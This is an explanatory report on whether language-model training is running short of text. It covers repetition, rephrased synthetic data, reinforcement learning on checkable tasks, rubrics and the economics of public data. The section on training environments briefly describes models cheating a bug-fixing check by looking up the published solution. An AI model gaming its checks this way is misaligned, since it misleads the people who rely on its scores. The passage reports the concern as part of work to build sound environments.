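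Some languages are already short of text. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, while other estimates of English's share of the web range from 20% to 59%. If there are 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text, a language with 0.1% of it has 100 billion tokens, less than a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Whether English text runs out in 2027 or 2032 hardly matters to a developer working in that language.

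The uneven coverage also makes the global total less certain. If English accounts for only 20% of the web, Common Crawl underrepresents other languages, and the total could be 2.25 times as large. The extra text would postpone exhaustion by only about a year at fivefold growth, and it would not ease the shortage in languages whose speakers publish little online.

Coverage of subjects is just as uneven. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* notes that younger men write a disproportionate share of the text in these archives, so their interests are probably overrepresented. A developer could add 10 trillion tokens of general web pages without adding any mention of a little-known medical condition or a local planning rule. Errors on such subjects can therefore persist however much unused text remains on other subjects.

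## How far can repetition and machine-written text stretch the supply?

Developers who run short of new text can train on the old text again or have a model rewrite it. Repeating text a few times works nearly as well as adding new text, and rewriting it helps further, at least in small experiments. Neither method supplies facts that nobody has written down.

### What a second reading is worth

The usual estimate comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, and had some of them read the same text hundreds of times. They measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen (lower is better). They assumed that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Adding up the repeats gives the amount of new text that would be worth as much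 as the repeated dataset:

*D*′ = *U* + *U* × *R*\* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*))

*U* is the amount of distinct text, *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass, and *R*\* is a constant estimated at about 15.4. With that value, each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before. Four passes mean three repeats, so the dataset is worth 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)), or about 3.7, times its size. The same formula gives the other rows.

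| Passes | Worth, in datasets of new text | Average worth of a repeat, relative to new text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 91% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 80% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 64% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 36% |
| No limit | 16.4 | Falls towards zero |

Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for repetition, so the formula applies instead to the 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct text behind it. Four passes over that text would be worth about 220 to 370 trillion tokens, which is roughly Epoch AI's estimate. Sixteen passes would be worth 635 to 1,060 trillion.

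The evidence for four passes is good. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on four passes through 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on a single pass through 178 billion. The evidence for sixteen is weaker, because the formula allows for repetition becoming useless but not harmful. A model trained too often on the same text starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting other text, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues excluded runs they had identified as overfitted when they fitted the formula, and they acknowledge that it badly underestimates the loss of models that failed partway through 44 passes.

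Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided the assumption by measuring directly how much repeats are worth. They trained models of each size for a single pass on different amounts of new text, then looked up how much new text would have given the same loss as a repeated run. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text, in line with the older formula. Later passes lost value much faster. In about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check, the model ended up worse than one trained on the text only once, a result the older formula can't produce.

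They also estimated the number of passes *P* at which the average repeat is worth half as much as new text:

*P* ≈ 2.7 × (*D*/*N*)^0.24

Here *D* is the total number of tokens the model reads, including repeats, and *N* is its number of parameters. At 100 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio Meta used for Llama 4 Behemoth, *P* is about 8. Eight passes would then be worth about 4.5 datasets (1 + 7 × 0.5). The older formula gives 6.6, because under it the average repeat doesn't fall to half value until about the 25th pass. This supports Epoch AI's decision to assume that repetition multiplies the supply by no more than five.

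#### Larger models and the same text

The harm from repetition also depends on the size of the model. Chai and Xiong found that the extra loss, compared with reading the same amount of new text, was roughly proportional to

*R* × *N*/*U*

so doubling a model's size while keeping the text fixed roughly doubles the harm. When they gave every model the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of distinct text grew along with the model, the best number hardly changed.

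That result may not hold for developers who keep building larger models from the same web. The 2-billion-parameter model had only half a token of distinct text per parameter. A model with 15 trillion parameters, the size that the Chinchilla ratio suggests for 300 trillion tokens, would have four to seven. It could probably make more than four passes over its text without much harm, though nobody has published a test at anything like that size.

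The order of repetition also matters. Models did much worse when trained several times on one part of the text before moving to the next than when trained on the whole dataset in each pass.

### Getting more from a fixed amount of text

Developers can also use extra compute to learn more from each pass. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. With the usual training settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it overfitted. They fixed this with weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, making memorising harder. Their largest models did best with about 30 times the standard amount.

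They then trained several models on the same text, each with a different random start, and averaged their predictions. Such a group is called an ensemble. They estimated that the standard method would have needed 2.09 times as much text to match the single 1.4-billion-parameter model with strong weight decay, and 3.75 times as much to match an ensemble of five. The standard method already repeated the text as often as was useful, so these gains are in addition to those from repetition. The larger figure in the paper's summary, 5.17, is a projection for infinitely many models of infinite size.

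This result is hard to apply to frontier models because the method takes so much compute. The five models have 7 billion parameters in total, 700 times what the Chinchilla ratio suggests for 200 million tokens. At the same ratio, 80 trillion tokens of distinct text would require 2,800 trillion parameters. Training for eight passes would take about 10^31 FLOP, some 20,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Developers could use a version that needs less compute, but the gains would presumably be smaller.

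Kim and colleagues found a way to avoid running several models for each answer. They had an ensemble of eight models write text, then trained a single model, the same size as one member of the ensemble, on a mixture of that text and the original. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. However, when they trained models from scratch, their largest dataset had 1.6 billion tokens, less than a twenty-thousandth of what Alibaba used for Qwen3. Their projection that the gains will persist with more text is therefore a long extrapolation.

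The papers from 2026 mostly refine this approach, again with small models. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that strong weight decay cuts the penalty for overfitting by about 70%. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, showed that when models are trained on 100 million tokens, following earlier advice makes them worse once compute exceeds about 10^19 FLOP. When they adjusted the weight decay to each model's size and number of passes over the data, and spent some of the compute on ensembles, loss kept falling as compute increased. Their largest single model had 398 million parameters.

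#### Do diffusion models need less text?

A diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random, while an ordinary language model learns to predict the next token. The hidden tokens change each time a passage is repeated, so the diffusion model trains on a slightly different task. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reported that diffusion models clearly outperform ordinary ones when text is scarce and compute is plentiful.

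Later work suggests that the ordinary models in these comparisons had poor settings. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the advantage on 100 million tokens, where a diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and an ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper limit on that model's true loss, so the two are roughly level. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the advantage to hiding tokens, and finds that ordinary models with suitable settings can match it.

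Hiding tokens is still useful. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on both a clean copy of the text and a copy with some tokens hidden. They estimate that this was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text, on top of the gain from weight decay.

### Three kinds of machine-written text

Synthetic data is training text that a model has written. A model can rephrase an existing document in another form, such as a list of questions and answers, or write new exercises with solutions. In distillation, developers train one model on the output of a stronger one. These practices overlap, because a model that rephrases a document may add things it learned elsewhere.

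#### Rephrasing

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrite 164,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, up to 32 times each. They trained models with 300 million parameters on the originals and the rewrites together. With 32 rewrites per document, the models did as well as if they had been trained on 1.48 times as much human text, and more rewrites would probably have added little. The researchers raised that figure to 1.80 by splitting each document into pieces and inserting short explanations of how one piece leads to the next.

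Llama had been trained on far more than those 164,000 documents, so some of the gain could be distillation. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) largely rule this out in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They trained a model on a single pass through 5 billion tokens of web text. They then used 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model to train it to follow instructions, and had it rewrite the whole collection. A new model of the same size was trained on a mixture of originals and rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new model had a lower loss than the best model trained only on the originals, regardless of the number of passes over them. On general knowledge and common-sense questions, though, training on the originals alone gave better results until the training budget exceeded six passes' worth of compute.

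A model can learn from text written by another model that was trained on only the same documents, which seems odd. This may be because working out a detailed original from a looser summary is useful training, an explanation Kim and colleagues suggest for a related result. The rewrites contain no new information, but they make the new model train on the old information in a different way.

In a second experiment, Roberts and colleagues trained a model with 22 billion parameters using 10^22 FLOP, about a fifty-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. This time human text was plentiful, and the rewrites came from SmolLM2, a smaller model trained with about ten times as much compute. They had predicted from smaller runs that a mixture containing 32% rewrites would work best, and it beat the three other mixtures they tried. The new model also predicted text better than SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 sources,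 so a model can outperform the one that wrote part of its training text.

The gains were very uneven across the 16 sources. Average loss fell from 1.061 to 0.983 (in bits per byte, which adjusts for the length of the text), but a third of that improvement came from one source of computer code. On Wikipedia articles loss fell only from 0.726 to 0.716, and on one large collection of English web pages it didn't fall at all. Of the 16 sources, Wikipedia is probably the closest to a test of answering factual questions, though predicting an article isn't the same task.

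Developers already rephrase text on a large scale. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) mentions Nemotron-CC, a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens that includes rephrased web pages. It also reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model produced better training text than a 70-billion-parameter model that used a different method, at up to 30 times lower cost. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from a company that prepares training data, says the company's rephrased text went into a 7-trillion-token dataset for a commercial model. These examples show that rephrasing trillions of tokens is practical, but not how much human text it replaces at that scale.

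#### Generating exercises

The measured gains from exercises level off sooner. Roberts and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Qin and colleagues in which a model with 123 billion parameters generated mathematical training material from web documents. Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters improved as they trained on more of it, but the gains levelled off at around 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of the text Alibaba used to train Qwen3.

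Repeating a small set of worked examples may be a better use of compute than adding new ones. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) took a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters and trained it further on worked examples of long reasoning. For the same number of training steps, going over 200 examples many times improved its reasoning more than going over a larger set once. A shortage of worked examples may therefore matter less than a shortage of pretraining text.

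#### Distillation

The second experiment by Roberts and colleagues also shows how much a better-trained teacher can contribute. SmolLM2 had trained on specialised collections of mathematics and code that were missing from the experiment's human text, and the new model learned from them indirectly through SmolLM2's rewrites. When it trained on the rewrites alone, its loss fell from 1.33 to 0.80 on mathematics and from 1.04 to 0.53 on code, far more than on ordinary web text.

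This is a cheap way for a developer to catch up with a stronger model. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to use as the teacher, but it can use an ensemble of its own models, as Kim and colleagues did in 2025.

The table lists the gains that researchers have expressed as an equivalent amount of human text.

| Method | Equivalent to how many times as much text | Scale of the test |
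|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 2.09 | 1.4 billion parameters, 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay and an ensemble of five | 3.75 | Five models of that size, 200 million tokens |
| Extra copies with hidden tokens, on top of weight decay | About 1.3 | Up to 1.4 billion parameters, 200 to 400 million tokens |
| 32 rephrasings of each document | 1.48 | 300 million parameters, 200 million tokens |
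| 32 explanations inserted into each document | 1.80 | 300 million parameters, 200 million tokens |

Kim and colleagues found in 2026 that their synthetic text still helped when they combined it with ensembles, but multiplying all these figures together would be reckless. Even a combination that doubled the effective stock of text would make it last only about ten months longer if compute grows fivefold a year, because twice the text takes four times the compute.

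### Does machine-written text make models worse?

Many people expect models trained on other models' writing to deteriorate. Shumailov and colleagues described this effect, known as model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024. As *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) summarises it, when each model in a series is trained on the previous one's output, the models gradually retain less of the original text, until the final one produces uniform and often meaningless output.

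Rare cases disappear first. Suppose that one text in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and that each new model learns from 1,000 texts written by the previous one. Even if every model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training text, there is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that the first model's 1,000 texts never mention the disease. In that case, no later model can learn about it. After five rounds, the chance that the disease has vanished is about 73%. A subject that comes up in one text in ten would almost certainly survive all five rounds.

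The obvious remedy is to keep the human text. If every model in the example also reads the original 1,000 texts, each one reads about the disease at least once. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that error stays within a limit when developers add synthetic text to the human text instead of replacing it. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) also relies on this result. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves for a simplified model that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data fully replaces real data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome.

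*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a much less optimistic result, a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. The two results are compatible, because an error rate that stays under a limit may also never fall below a certain level. A developer could then avoid runaway errors and still gain nothing from adding more of the mixed text.

So far, the experiments support the optimists. In 2025, Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model write text, then trained a new model of the same size on that text mixed with the original human text. The new model was clearly better than the first. They also criticise Gerstgrasser's comparisons for matching neither compute nor data, so their own test is the better evidence. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) covers over a thousand models with up to 3 billion parameters.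 The best mixtures with rephrased text were about 30% synthetic, while rephrased text alone did worse than human text. Training on model-written textbooks did produce some of the patterns of collapse. The paper adds that the pessimistic theory relies on highly simplified models and that the theory's language experiments were basic.

These tests cover a single round, whereas collapse develops over many. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* tracked which grade-school mathematics skills a version of Llama 3 had mastered before and after training on accumulated synthetic data. It warns that the changes can build up over repeated rounds until the model loses some of its rarer abilities. An average score could hide such losses for a long time.

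#### Unlabelled machine text on the web

Keeping human text is easy if a developer can identify it, but that is increasingly hard on the open web. Roberts and colleagues dealt with the problem by using only pages collected before 2023, when much less online text was machine-written. A frontier developer can keep an archive of such pages too, but it won't cover later events. For those, the developer has to sort human from machine writing or accept a mixture.

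Rewriting is riskiest for languages with little text online, which are also the ones that most need more. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) points out that generated text can easily overwhelm a small body of human writing. Automatic filters may make this worse by removing authentic but unusual language and keeping fluent machine text.

### What rewriting can and cannot add

Suppose a council publishes a notice that changes a local planning rule, and the notice is the only source. A model can rewrite the notice as questions and answers, which is closer to how people will ask about it. It can write practice cases that apply the rule to a garage or a loft. It can also produce 30 versions of the notice, so that a new model's training includes the rule 30 times and the model is more likely to reproduce it correctly. All three kinds of rewriting could reduce errors about facts that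 the public text already contains.

Repeating a fact in this way doesn't reveal missing facts. Kalai and colleagues estimated how many facts a training text lacks from the number that appear in it exactly once. Rewriting every notice thirty times would leave almost no facts that appear only once, but the text would lack as many facts as before. The estimate works only if the mentions of a fact are independent, and rewrites of the same notice aren't.

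A rewrite can also introduce mistakes. If the model misreads the date in the notice in one version out of 30, the other 29 will probably outweigh it, but if it makes the same mistake every time, the 30 wrong copies will outweigh the original. The experiments on rewriting measured loss and scores on standard tests, so they don't show how often this happens or whether models trained on rewrites make fewer false statements.

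Rewriting existing text cannot reveal what the council's notice says if it was never published, or the side effects of a drug that nobody has studied. A model could guess, but training on its guesses would only teach the next model to state them more confidently. To learn such facts, someone has to observe, measure or ask, and then write down the answer.

A model can, however, derive new facts that follow from what is already known. Even if no document gives the product of two particular ten-digit numbers, a model can work it out and a calculator can check the result. The same is true of many mathematical proofs and computer programs, which can be new and correct without any new observation of the world.

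## Can practice on checkable tasks take the place of human text?

When software can check a model's answers to a task, the model can learn the task by trial and error, without human examples to copy. This method, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, can replace some of the human text used to teach models skills such as programming, but it is a poor replacement for text that states facts.

Suppose the task is to write a program that counts the working days between two dates, and someone has written ten tests for it. The model writes eight different programs. Two pass all the tests and score 1, and the other six score 0. In a common version of the method, which Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the training procedure compares each score with the average for the group:

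*A* = (*r* − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

Here *r* is a program's score and *A* is its advantage. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A* is about 1.7 for each program that passed and −0.6 for each that failed. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make every token of the two programs that passed more likely and every token of the other six less likely. After practising on many such tasks, the model might pass six times out of eight.

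The model writes all the attempts itself, so a developer can produce as much of this training material as it has compute for. But people still have to supply the tasks and the checks. Software can make more tasks from what they write. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of existing problems so that a model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. Hugging Face's *Environments* lists a suite of 400 environments that generate reasoning problems automatically, with adjustable difficulty. Someone had to write those generators, though, which is much easier for puzzles than for legal questions.

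### What makes a good training environment

A training environment consists of tasks, the tools a model may use on them, and automatic checks. For a newsletter from Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who make or use these environments. One typical environment is a copy of a software project with a known bug. The model can edit and run the code, and it passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed. Another is an imitation of Airbnb where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates.

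The interviewees' most consistent demand was for checks that a model can't cheat. In the bug-fixing task, a model might search for the published solution or open a later version of the project that already contains the fix. It would then get full marks and learn to look up fixes instead of working them out. Checks can also penalise good work. Latent Space's *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* describes a simulated sales database that sometimes returns old data. A model that acts sensibly on that data gets a low score and learns to avoid the correct procedure.

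Tasks must also be neither too easy nor too hard. If all eight programs pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed on at least 2% or 3% of attempts. At 2%, the chance of at least one success is only 15% in a group of eight attempts, but 73% in a group of 64. One person suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since some of the impossible ones become possible as the model improves. The same person suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

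The tasks should vary in difficulty but be related enough to draw on shared skills. Interviewees found it hard to produce many more of them without lowering the quality, mainly because the people writing them need supervision.

### How much can a pass or a fail teach?

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that this kind of training is extremely inefficient. He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. He estimates that for most of pretraining, each new token gives a model about 3 bits to learn from. An attempt at a task gives at most one bit, however long the attempt is, because the model learns only whether it passed.

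It usually gives less than one. If a share *p* of attempts pass, the result of one attempt carries

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits. That is 1 bit when half the attempts pass, but only 0.14 when 2% do. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a rough minimum for a long reasoning attempt and guesses that the longest tasks take about a million. The table applies the formula to his figures.

| Training | Most that a million tokens can teach |
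|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 3 million bits |
| Attempts of 10,000 tokens, half of which pass | 100 bits |
| Attempts of 10,000 tokens, 2% of which pass | 14 bits |
| Attempts of a million tokens, half of which pass | 1 bit |

The estimate of 3 bits per token may be too high. Ord checks it against the size of GPT-4 by assuming that each parameter can store about 30 bits, which is probably generous. But even at a tenth of a bit per token, the figure for pretraining would be a thousand times the one in the second row.

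Practice plainly works, but Ord suggests that it makes models much better at a narrow range of tasks. One DeepMind program, for example, was superhuman at Go but couldn't have played noughts and crosses. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, so models improved on all of them at once, whereas practice may improve only what a developer chooses to practise. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* also estimates that practice needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from using 100 times more compute when answering, though Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data on this thin.

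Ord acknowledges the obvious reply, that some bits are worth more than others. Knowing whether a program works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that a model learns less from imitating its own successful attempts token by token than from a pass or fail. Imitation supplies more bits, but according to the post, most of them have nothing to do with succeeding. The post cites no measurements for this, but the claim fits the rapid gains that developers get from practice. Ord and the post agree that a few relevant bits can adjust a model that is already close to solving a task but couldn't teach it English.

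#### More feedback from each attempt

Developers can also get more than a pass-or-fail result from an attempt. When a program crashes, the computer usually reports the line and the type of error. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) gave the same model that report and its failed program, then recalculated how likely each token of the program was. A token that becomes much less likely once the model has the error report is probably part of the mistake. Training then shifts the original model towards the recalculated probabilities. On a set of competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for a strong version of the pass-or-fail method. It needed a quarter as many attempts to match the older method's final score.

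Another option is to have a stronger model grade every token, as Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* recommends. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports that this method took 1,800 hours of processor time to reach 70% on a mathematics competition, compared with 17,920 hours for reinforcement learning. Like other forms of distillation, it is little help to the developer of the strongest model. The stronger model may also give a good grade to a step that leads to a wrong answer. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tries to fix this by comparing the grades with the results of the check.

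So Ord's figures describe a limit on pass-or-fail training, and developers can partly get around it when a task produces informative errors. Programming errors often include the line number where the problem occurred, but a wrong answer to a history question doesn't show where the mistake was made.

### New abilities, or better use of old ones?

If practice only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, everything it can do must still come from pretraining text. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Suppose practice raises a model's success rate on a problem from 5% to 80% per attempt. The improvement is huge with one attempt but almost disappears with 128, because even before practice the model would have succeeded at least once 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.95^128). The share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts is called pass@*k*.

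*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model with 128 attempts solved about 9% more problems before training than after. Training seems to have made the model repeat its most common approaches and abandon rarer ones that sometimes worked.

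A smaller test had a similar result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a model answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

One objection is that a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and 128 attempts give it many chances to get lucky. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds that training then helps at every value of *k*. But luck probably doesn't explain most of what Yue and colleagues found. They read the untrained model's solutions to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Programs also rarely pass a full set of tests by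 luck.

Better evidence for new abilities comes from tasks that the untrained model can't do at all. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model that never solved a family of programming puzzles in 128 attempts solved all the test puzzles after training in stages. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) offer a convincing explanation of why the results conflict. They pretrained small models entirely on artificial arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 steps, so they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. Practising on problems of that length improved the first attempt but not pass@128. Practising on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the models could only occasionally solve, raised pass@128 even on problems of 15 to 20 steps. The researchers counted a solution only if every step was right, so luck can't account for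 the gain.

Cai and colleagues found a way to use problems beyond that range. In each of three rounds, they gave a model about 20 of a teacher's worked solutions to problems at or just past the model's limit, then let it practise. Averaged over five models and three sets of mathematics problems, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while with ordinary practice it fell by 0.5 points. The worked solutions are a tiny amount of text, but the improvement apparently depended on them.

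Models may need similar help to combine skills. In *Composition-RL*, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of three-part problems after practising on pairs of joined problems, compared with 40% after ordinary practice. In *Select and Improve* (2026), though, even a model that had mastered each part separately did not improve with practice on combined problems unless its earlier training had included a few simple combinations.

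Practice can therefore add new abilities, but so far they have all been close to old ones. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and frontier developers have their models practise on far more tasks, so it is unknown how far practice could gradually extend a large model's abilities. The distinction between adding an ability and making an old one more reliable also matters less on long tasks, because greater reliability at each step can let a model finish tasks it almost never finished before. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will finish about once in a million attempts. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will finish 82% of the time.

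### Advice, history and law

Most everyday questions have no automatic check. There is no test to run on an essay about the causes of the First World War or on advice to a tenant whose landlord won't return a deposit. Practice in mathematics and code will help with these only if the gains carry over.

The evidence that practice on checkable tasks improves other abilities is weak. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that practised separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each of them, but their gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that needed two skills together. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. If practice transfers so poorly within mathematics, it may not transfer to a subject as different as tenancy law. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't improve other abilities as much.

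Zhang and colleagues tested a simple kind of transfer, in which the arithmetic stays the same but the story changes, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Practice carried the skill over well when the second setting made up 1% of the pretraining text, but failed when it made up 0.1% or none. The 1% figure shouldn't be applied directly to frontier models, which are trained on so much text that even a tiny share of it is large. But the result suggests that practice can't make up for a subject's near absence from the training text, and more text would help most on those subjects.

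Developers can also extend practice to these subjects by grading answers with a rubric, a list of criteria like the ones in HealthBench. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), language models used reference answers to write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of a large set of medical and scientific questions. Each item was marked essential, important, optional or a pitfall. For a question about whether two medicines are safe together, an essential item might be a warning about bleeding, and a pitfall might be telling the patient to stop both at once. A model then graded each attempt against the rubric, and the total score replaced a pass-or-fail grade. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this work, describes an experiment in which combining rubrics with automatic checks worked better than using either alone.

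A rubric checks only what its items cover. If the answer about medicines includes the warning but also gives a false maximum dose, and no item mentions the dose, it scores as well as a true answer. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the false dose as well as the warning. Rubrics also still require human knowledge, because someone has to write the reference answers. Rubrics probably make advice more complete and better organised, as the HealthBench scores suggest, but not necessarily more accurate.

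### What practice does to factual accuracy

The same flaw can arise inside a model's reasoning. A pass-or-fail check covers only the final answer, but training makes every token of a successful attempt more likely, including any false statements. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) measured this effect. In its example, a model asked to name the highest mountain considers whether Everest is in Arizona, rejects the idea and gives the right answer. Because the answer is right, training also reinforces the text that places Everest in Arizona.

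Atmakuru and Goyal trained six models, with up to 30 billion parameters, on questions about general knowledge or about a collection of stories and articles. Between a quarter and just over half of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false statement. The researchers turned false statements from successful attempts into multiple-choice questions and tested the models on them throughout training. The models became 4.83 percentage points more likely to pick the false statement, compared with only 0.17 points for false statements about questions that weren't used in training. Training had almost the same effect when the model had rejected the statement later in its reasoning. The models also became about 7% less likely to abstain when asked about these statements.

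Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that picking a false statement from a list is not the same as writing one in an answer, but the models also became more likely to write the false statements when given the original questions. The training brought only small benefits, since two passes through the general-knowledge questions improved the models' scores on new ones by only about 3%.

Other studies found related problems. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), training a model to reason before it acted sharply increased how often it made up uses of its tools, while the same training without the reasoning step increased this only moderately. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that evidence is growing that reasoning models hallucinate more, but that researchers disagree about whether this holds for models given the full range of later training.

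OpenAI's results on ChatGPT prompts are a good reason to doubt that practice on checkable tasks makes models less truthful. On those prompts, gpt-5-thinking was more accurate than gpt-5-main, and o3 did about as well as GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length. These models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of practice, but it does show that a developer can train a model to reason without making it less truthful. The harm that Atmakuru and Goyal measured is best seen as a result of checking only the final answer. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) proposes to reduce it by scoring individual steps as well.

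#### Learning when not to answer

Practice can also teach a model to abstain, if wrong answers score lower than abstentions. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an obscure question. One guess is right, five are wrong, and in two attempts the model says it doesn't know. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, the mean score is 0.125. The wrong guesses and the abstentions all score below the mean, so training makes them less likely. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the mean falls to −1.75. The abstentions, at 0, are then above the mean, so training makes them more likely and the wrong guesses less likely.

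This is the penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, used as a training signal. Researchers are already trying such methods, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) mentions several that penalise false statements or reward truthful ones. These methods need no new text, only questions with known answers and a decision about how heavily to penalise wrong answers.

Practice can teach a model to look things up too. A developer can build an imitation of a financial database, ask the model for a company's growth rate over five years, and check its answer. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used biographies of invented people to test whether models could combine a fact they had memorised with one in a document they had just been given. Models trained only to copy worked examples got 90% right on familiar facts and patterns of reasoning but 18% on new ones.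 Reinforcement learning closed much of that gap, provided the model had first learned separately to recall memorised facts and to use facts from a document.

### Facts that no check can supply

Practice is a very slow way to learn a fact that a model can't look up or work out. A sentence that gives someone's birthday narrows 365 possible dates to one. A model that has to guess, and learns only whether each guess is right, would need 183 attempts on average, even if it never repeated a date. Whoever wrote the check would also need to know the birthday already.

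Some checks produce new information. Running a program can show that it is faster than any earlier one, and a laboratory instrument connected to a model could provide the result of an experiment that nobody has done before. In both cases, the model learns the information from a measurement that someone arranged.

Most everyday facts cannot be checked by running a program. If a council has not published a planning rule, for example, a model cannot learn it from practice or from rewritten versions of existing text. Someone could telephone the council and write a task that checks for the right answer, but after the call it would be simpler to write the rule down and let the model read it.

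## Who has a reason to pay for good public data?

Someone still has to make that telephone call and write down the answer, and whoever pays for it may gain very little, because once a fact is public, people can use it without helping to pay for it. Economists call something a public good if many people can use it at once and nobody can easily exclude those who don't pay. Markets usually produce too little of such goods, which is a reason to expect a shortage of text that would correct a model's errors about obscure facts.

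### Eight developers and one dataset

Suppose an accurate collection of every local planning rule in a country would cost $10 million to make and would be worth $3 million to each of eight developers. It should be made, because it would be worth $24 million to the developers together. But a developer that paid for it alone would lose $7 million, while one that waited for somebody else to pay would gain $3 million.

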